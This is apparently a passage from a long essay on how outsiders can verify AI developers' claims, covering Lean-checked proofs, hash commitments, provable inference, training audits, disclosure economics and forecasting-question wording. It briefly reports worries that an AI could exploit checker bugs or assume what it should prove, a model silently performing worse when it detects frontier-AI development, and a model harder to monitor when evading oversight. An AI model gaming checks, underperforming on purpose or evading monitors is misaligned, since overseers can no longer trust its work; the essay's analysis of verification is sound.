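3. Does the code prove that statement? A tool called Comparator checks the theorem against a separately written copy of the statement. According to its page on Reservoir, a site for Lean software, it also rejects any axiom that is not on an approved list. Without that check, an AI could simply assume what it was supposed to prove.
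4. Is the proof valid? Several independent checkers accepted it. One of them needed about 28 minutes for the whole proof, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The last question became more pressing in 2026, when people used AI to find bugs in Lean's kernel and some worried that an AI would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he built a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes only that standard set theory is sound.

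A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had published only a four-page note with the code, and no paper. Mathematicians therefore did not have to trust Anthropic to know that the hypothesis was true, even before they understood why it was. They still have only Alpöge's account of how much of the work Claude did.

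### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was more mixed. About 45% of its 722 manuscripts, all by an unreleased model, came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Alex Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

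A paper's Lean code may not cover its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. By mid-November nobody had systematically asked all four questions about the collection, though Xena's author had no reason to expect failures.

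A proof also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. This figure is useful but depends on OpenAI's count.

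In August, OpenAI published Lean-checked solutions to ten open problems, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not disclose how many other problems it had tried. Reports of the cost differ. Willison gives just under $2,000 per problem, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* gives roughly $2,000 for all ten.

### Was the result new?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that GPT-5 had in fact found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI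 researchers deleted or revised theirs.

Lean could not have caught this mistake, because an old proof passes as easily as a new one. But outsiders could correct it without OpenAI's help because the earlier papers were public. Tao and other mathematicians pointed out that finding those papers was useful in itself.

It is harder to tell whether a new proof borrows its ideas. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that after the August release, two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in the checked proofs. Some experts called this research misconduct, though they and OpenAI could agree that the proofs were valid. OpenAI told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026) that it took responsibility for the results' correctness, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would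 make small updates to the paper.

Developers sometimes disclose how much people helped their models. For First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians posed to AI in early 2026, OpenAI said its staff had arranged an exchange between its model and ChatGPT and had picked the best of a few attempts at some problems. It admitted that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. Outsiders could check the submitted proofs, but they could not check OpenAI's description of the process or the conditions behind its Olympiad result.

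### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

Biologists can't verify a discovery as easily as mathematicians can. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

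Anthropic's answer, if true, rules out the obvious ways the Copenhagen data could have reached the project. It doesn't address Mestre's own explanation, because people could have steered the agents without seeing that data. Other biologists can test whether the enzyme system exists and what it does. To find out who steered the search, an investigator would need Anthropic's instructions to the agents and the complete logs, including any earlier searches that failed. Dated files in Copenhagen could show that the team had the finding first, but not that Claude used it.

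### Released weights and secret questions

A developer can make many claims about a model testable by releasing its weights. A tester can then download them, run the model on rented chips with any harness, and repeat the test as often as needed without the developer knowing. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, runs on eight H100 chips. Renting them would cost $16 an hour at the $2 per chip hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs. Most evaluators can afford this, though a long test with many attempts can take thousands of hours.

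Published weights don't show what data or how much computing power went into a model, and the company may serve its customers a different version. The most capable models are also closed. Developers have a safety reason for this as well as a commercial one, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

With a closed model, the best option is usually a held-out test set, like the secret questions that some leaderboard organisers already use. If the organiser also publishes questions of similar difficulty, it can compare the two scores to look for contamination. Suppose a model gets 80% on 100 public questions and 65% on 100 secret ones. The standard error of the difference is

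√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 6.2 points

The 15-point gap is 2.4 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. With only 50 secret questions, the same gap would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Secret question sets therefore have to be fairly large, and somebody has to pay experts to replace questions that may have leaked during tests of closed models.

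### Fixing a claim in advance with a hash

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Sutherland used such a hash to confirm that his copy of the Riemann statement was identical to one someone else had published.

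Hashes also let people prove that they wrote something before a certain date without revealing it at the time:

1. The developer writes down a prediction, a result or a plan for a test, and adds a long random string.
2. It publishes the hash somewhere that records the date.
3. Later it publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The random string prevents anyone from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

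Publishing a hash of a prediction before the result is known takes almost no effort, but a developer can cheat by publishing 101 hashes, one for each whole-number score from 0 to 100, and later revealing only the correct prediction. Readers therefore have to know how many hashes it published. A hash also can't show that a result is true. Hashes work best for test plans. If a developer commits to a checkpoint, harness, effort setting and number of attempts before it runs a benchmark, it can't quietly choose the most flattering combination afterwards.

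### Proving which model answered

People who use a model over the internet can't see which model answers them. A routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the answer (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Evaluators have the related problem of confirming that the public gets the model they tested.

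In November 2026 Anthropic and outside cryptographers released FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this with a zkSNARK, a short proof that somebody carried out a calculation correctly. The proof doesn't reveal the model's weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the details:

1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. This takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests.
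2. The customer downloads the commitment, a file of 6.5 megabytes.
3. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that the committed model generated it. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes.
4. The customer checks the proof, which takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Proving an answer takes about 72 times as much chip time as generating it, and 94 times at the heaviest load that Anthropic tested, which is far too much to prove every answer. If customers asked for proofs of a random 1% of answers, total chip time would rise by about 72%. A provider that substituted another model in 5% of its answers would have a 99% chance of failing at least one of 100 checks. Random checks only work if the provider can't tell in advance which answers it will have to prove.

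Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of it as "intermediate progress". The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

The proof also shows only that a particular set of weights produced an answer. Customers could learn something about safety from the commitment only if an evaluator had tested the committed model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes another complication. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable would silently perform worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. If a company did this through a hidden instruction, the weights would be unchanged, so the proof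 would have to cover the whole prompt to reveal the instruction.

Cheaper methods give weaker guarantees:

- **Spot checks.** Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to the weights and to the values the model computed on the way to an answer. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* explains that the customer then picks a random spot near the output and follows one path back through the model's layers. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof in an earlier system with a much smaller model, but a single path can miss a small change elsewhere.
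- **Fingerprints.** Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, record compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Another party can check them for a fraction of the original cost, but it needs the weights to do so. That makes the method more useful for open models than for closed ones.
- **Hardware attestation.** Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that this is already available, but that the guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Customers must therefore trust the chipmaker and whoever has access to the building.

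Companies that sell verification also self-report. noze found that outsiders could not reproduce the speed figures that one such company, Attestable, published in August 2026.

FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that these tools also help detect insider tampering, which gives developers their own reason to adopt them.

### Proofs about training

To prove what went into a model, a developer could publish hashes of the training data and of the checkpoints saved during training. An auditor would pick random stretches of the run, repeat each from its saved checkpoint, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 800,000 chip hours, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour. A developer of that size can afford this, but the auditor would need the weights and the data. Chips also round slightly differently from one run to the next, so the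 auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

Such a check could confirm that the declared data produced the declared model, but it could not rule out an undeclared run elsewhere. Tamper-resistant logs on the chips don't yet exist at the necessary scale. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) argues that checks on training are arguably more demanding than checks that chips are running only permitted models. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who does not claim to be an expert, found in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for verifying an international AI agreement were not ready to deploy.

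### The strongest check for each claim

The methods above work best when the developer can hand over what the claim is about, such as a proof, a model or an answer. It can't do that for a claim that no incidents happened. Outsiders would need a complete record, which even the developer may not have. Hashes can stop a company from rewriting its logs later, but they can't show that the logs were accurate and complete to begin with. Invariant Systems' *Inference Receipts* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of AI outputs, explicitly assumes that whoever makes the records is honest.

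Claims about alignment are similar, because they cover how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Internal use does leave records, but they stay inside the company. For all three, the strongest check available is still an investigator whom the developer admits, either by choice or because the law requires it.

| Claim | Strongest check today | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
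| A theorem is true | A Lean proof that several independent checkers accept | That experts have read the formal statement correctly |
| A prediction or result existed by a certain date | A hash published in advance | That there were no other hashes for other outcomes |
| A downloadable model gets a certain score | An independent rerun with secret questions | That the questions are sound |
| A closed model gets a certain score | A third party's test with secret questions | That the public gets the same version and the questions haven't leaked |
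| A particular model wrote an answer | A cryptographic proof for some open models, hardware attestation for others | That the committed model is the one evaluators tested, or that the hardware is secure |
| An AI made a discovery with little human help | An outside review of all prompts and logs | That the logs include failed attempts and human guidance |
| A model took a certain amount of compute or data to train | An audit of training logs against invoices or power records | That there were no undeclared runs |
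| AI speeds up the company's own research | An outside evaluator with access to staff and internal data | The developer's data and the evaluator's reading of it |
| A model is aligned | Outside tests combined with records of real use | That it behaves the same way in untested situations |
| No serious incidents happened | An outside search of the logs, plus reports from victims and staff | That somebody recorded every event and knew what to look for |

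## How much weight should a developer's statement get, and how should a question be worded?

Without a proof, rerun or audit, readers have to decide how much to believe the developer. Economists have studied the same problem in markets where sellers know more about a product than buyers do. A buyer's conclusion should depend mainly on whether anyone can check the seller's claims.

### When silence is bad news

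Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed checkable claims in 1981. Suppose every developer has run the same test, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and anyone can verify a published score. If nobody published, readers would guess 50 for every model, so developers with more than 50 would publish. Readers would then guess 25 for the silent ones, and developers with more than 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developers with the lowest scores stay silent, so readers are right to infer a low score from silence.

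In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that this reasoning breaks down if readers don't know whether a developer has a result. Suppose only half of the developers have run the test. Those that scored below about 41 can now hide among the ones with no score. The silent group consists of the 50% that never ran the test, whose models would average 50, and the 21% that ran it and scored below 41, who average about 21:

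(0.50 × 50 + 0.21 × 21) / (0.50 + 0.21) ≈ 41

Readers therefore guess 41 for a silent developer, and any developer with a lower score gains by saying nothing. If 90% of developers have run the test, the cut-off falls to 24.

Scores on public benchmarks come closest to meeting Grossman and Milgrom's conditions, at least once customers can use the model, but a developer can still have several reasons for leaving one out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI's launch materials omitted GDPval, the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work. OpenAI could have run the test, and a good score would have supported its talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the omission is mild evidence of a poor score. But OpenAI may also have dropped GDPval because recent models score too high for the test to tell them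 apart.

Readers also have to notice that a score is missing, which is hard when a developer can choose from dozens of benchmarks. People were too trusting even in a simple laboratory game. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player tended to hide low numbers, and the second guessed too high when the number was hidden.

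A developer that publishes no score for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, may want to hide either a poor result or an alarmingly good one. A missing score is most informative when the developer published a score on the same test for its previous model, or when all its competitors publish theirs.

### When nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed claims that nobody can check in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a model's true risk lies anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer wants readers to believe it is 10 points lower. An exact figure is then useless, because the developer would subtract 10 if readers believed it, and would subtract more if readers added the 10 back.

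Readers can still learn from a rougher statement. Suppose the developer calls the risk "high" above 70 and "not high" below 70. Readers then assume the middle of the stated range, 85 or 35. A developer whose model is exactly at 70 wants readers to believe 60, which is 25 points from both, so neither statement serves it better. Above 70 the developer does better with "high", and below 70 with "not high", so readers can believe either statement. If the developer wanted readers to be off by 25 points or more, they could learn nothing from its statements.

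In this example, "high" narrows the risk to a range of 30 points, while "not high" leaves a range of 70. Favourable statements are less informative because a developer makes them in so many situations. The model leaves out lawsuits and reputation, which real developers have to worry about, so a "low" rating probably deserves somewhat more trust than the model implies.

Risk ratings belong in this category, as do estimates of how much AI speeds up a company's own research and assurances that no other incidents happened. Training compute and scores on private tests are in between, because readers can't check them but the developer has to consider that an auditor or prosecutor might later.

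### How far a statement should move a belief

Bayes's rule turns these ideas into numbers. If a reader starts out thinking that a claim has a 50% chance of being true, the probability after hearing it is

(0.5 × how often the developer makes the claim if it is true) / (0.5 × how often if it is true + 0.5 × how often if it is false)

Suppose a developer makes a favourable claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. If the claim had a 50% chance of being true before the developer made it, the probability afterwards is 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. The table applies the same calculation to other assumed rates.

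| What the developer does | How often if the claim is true | How often if it is false | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a favourable claim | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Does not make the favourable claim | 10% | 70% | 13% |
| Makes a claim against its interest | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Makes such a claim, but only reluctantly | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Does not make the claim, being reluctant | 60% | 95% | 39% |

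A statement's weight depends only on how many times more likely the developer is to make it if it is true than if it is false. A developer that rarely admits problems would almost never admit one falsely, so its admission is still strong evidence. But it usually stays silent whether or not there was a problem, so its clean incident record is only weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

The result also depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. The favourable statement in the first row would raise a 10% probability to 25%. Repeated statements from the same company add little, because a launch post, a system card and an interview are closer to one source than to three. By comparison, three independent sources, each with the same 3-to-1 ratio, would raise a 50% probability to 96%.

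Readers can take the rates from the developer's record on similar claims. For a score on a question-and-answer test, 30% is too pessimistic, since Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond and found no large exaggerations. For a vague claim about a model that nobody outside the developer can use, 30% may be too optimistic.

### Admissions that are also advertising

An admission of danger is against a company's interest only if the company loses by making it. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports two admissions that differ in this respect, both made at the model's launch.

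OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The rating is a warning, but it also describes a capability that security teams want to buy. If a company would give this rating to 20% of models that don't deserve it, whether to impress customers or as a precaution, the rating raises a 50% belief that the model deserves it to 82% instead of 95%.

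The rating is more credible because OpenAI slowed Astra's release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A company that only wanted attention could have announced the danger and sold the model to everyone the same day. But exclusive access can make a product more attractive, so it is hard to measure how much OpenAI gave up.

OpenAI also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this a serious decline. That admission doesn't help sell the model, so readers should take it close to face value. OpenAI added that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. This claim is reassuring and suits the company, so readers should treat it with the usual skepticism, even though it came with an admission.

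### The panel that was supposed to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract under which Microsoft would lose valuable commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI built AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to determine whether that condition has been met. A 2023 agreement reportedly instead defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits that early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

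In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The panel's confirmation would end the companies' revenue-sharing agreement and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early, so it made sense to give someone else the final decision. But Microsoft did not say in its announcement who would choose the experts or what definition of AGI they would use.

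The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, the companies amended the contract so that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft (2026) mentioned neither AGI nor the panel in its announcement, and Willison inferred that the clause was no longer in force. Neither company ever announced a ruling by the panel.

Four months later, at the Astra press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). He closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition, test or threshold.

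Under the October contract, a declaration would have cost Microsoft money and brought in the panel. By September it had no such consequences, and nobody had to check it. OpenAI also had something to gain because it was planning to list its shares, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out. If a company in that position would make such a remark 60% of the time when it had built AGI and 50% of the time when it hadn't, the remark should raise a 50% belief that it had built AGI to about 55%.

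### Rules for wording a question

A question writer can't make developers more truthful, but can make the outcome depend less on their choices.

1. Fix every definition and version by date, and copy the text into the question, because a developer can change its own web page. One of the 2025 survey questions got no answer after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. Even an ordinary word can cause trouble. Kalshi and Polymarket both took bets on whether the singer Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. She danced, but it was unclear whether she sang. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi settled at the last price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 for No, while Polymarket resolved Yes and traders disputed it.
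2. Name an outside source first and the developer second, and state how long to wait for the outside source.
3. State the harness, the number of attempts and the effort setting, and whether customers must be able to use the model.
4. Decide what happens if someone changes the test or no result appears. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of publishing a score, and a 60% chance of passing the bar if it does. If a missing score counts as No, the right forecast is 42%. If it voids the question, the right forecast is 60%. Either rule is fine, but a separate question on whether the company will publish helps readers to interpret the forecast.
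5. Separate "reports that" from "is true", starting with the title. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows a 44% chance before 2030, but the market pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed* AGI put "claim" in the title, and nobody could mistake its No for a verdict on the technology.
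6. Name an arbiter without a stake in the outcome, and a substitute. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, traders worried that a claim OpenAI made only to escape its contract would count as Yes. The market's creator had deleted their account, and a trader asked how to reach whoever would decide.

A question that relied on the Microsoft–OpenAI panel would have needed the fourth rule by April.

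### One weak question, rewritten

Polymarket asks whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI before 2027. Struct shows the market's rules and a count of 504 traders. Brockman is clearly an official representative, and AGI Society quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". But he avoided calling it a formal declaration, so careful readers could disagree about whether the market should pay out. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the question as having multiple sources and no tie-break. If traders dispute the result, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on it, and they may have bet on the market themselves.

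The version below asks about the following year.

| Original clause | Problem | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI or an official representative" | Covers any executive's remark | OpenAI, in a document on its website or a securities filing |
| "announces that it has created" | Hints and personal beliefs might count | States that a model it names is AGI, without "may", "could" or "era" |
| "an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" | No definition | AGI as OpenAI's charter defined it on January 1, 2027, with the text copied here |
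| "by December 31, 2026 ET" | No rule for retractions | Published in 2027, Eastern Time, and not withdrawn within 14 days |
| OpenAI's information, but also "a consensus of credible reporting" | The two may conflict | The document decides, and news reports only help to find it |
| No clause | OpenAI might abandon the term | If OpenAI publishes no such document, the answer is No |
| No clause on conflicts of interest | Voters may have bets | Two named people with no bets and no financial interest in an AI company decide, and a third breaks ties |

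OpenAI remains the only source, which is appropriate because the question is about what OpenAI will say. The title should therefore be "Will OpenAI formally claim AGI in 2027?"

Anyone who wants to forecast ability needs a second question, for instance whether an OpenAI model will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2027. Its criteria could read:

- The games and scoring rules are those in use on January 1, 2027. If ARC Prize replaces them and stops running the old version, the question is void.
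- ARC Prize's own result decides. If it has not tested a model within 90 days of release, OpenAI's score counts, provided that OpenAI used the same setup.
- The model must be available to the public and use ARC Prize's standard harness. Any effort setting that customers can buy is allowed, but only the first complete run at each setting counts.
- If nobody has tested a new OpenAI model by March 31, 2028, the question is void.
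- The arbiters are the same as for the other question.

This is easy to resolve but no longer about AGI. ARC Prize itself cautions that a near-perfect score on the benchmark would not prove that a model is AGI. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a broader test of ten very different tasks and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. Someone would have to judge whether the model succeeded at each task.

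### What strict criteria cost

Clear definitions prevent disputes, but every extra condition adds a way for a question to end without an answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write forecasting questions on current affairs and filter out any that seemed ambiguous, hard to resolve or poor in other ways. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained after filtering and removing duplicates.

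An expert then spent an average of 13 minutes checking each of 100 surviving questions and judged that three needed annulling. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped collection of the required figure, and for the other two, the permitted sources did not publish it. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions would need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Questions about AI may need annulling more often, because the only permitted source is often one company or a small evaluator that has not promised to publish the figure. Question writers should at least check that the source has published this kind of figure before.

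Outside results also take time. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score four months before Epoch AI could test the released model. A question due to resolve at the end of 2024 would have had no answer if it required an outside result, and would have resolved at 25% if OpenAI's figure counted. A question writer can avoid both problems by setting two dates, one for the model's release and a later one for the test result.

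On a site without real money, the arbiter can give a provisional answer based on the developer's figure and correct it later. A real-money market can't easily take back its payouts, so it has to wait before paying, and traders' money stays in it for longer. People who need to act within days, such as a security team deciding how urgently to patch its software, can't wait for the correction or the payout. They have to use the developer's statement and give it less than full weight.
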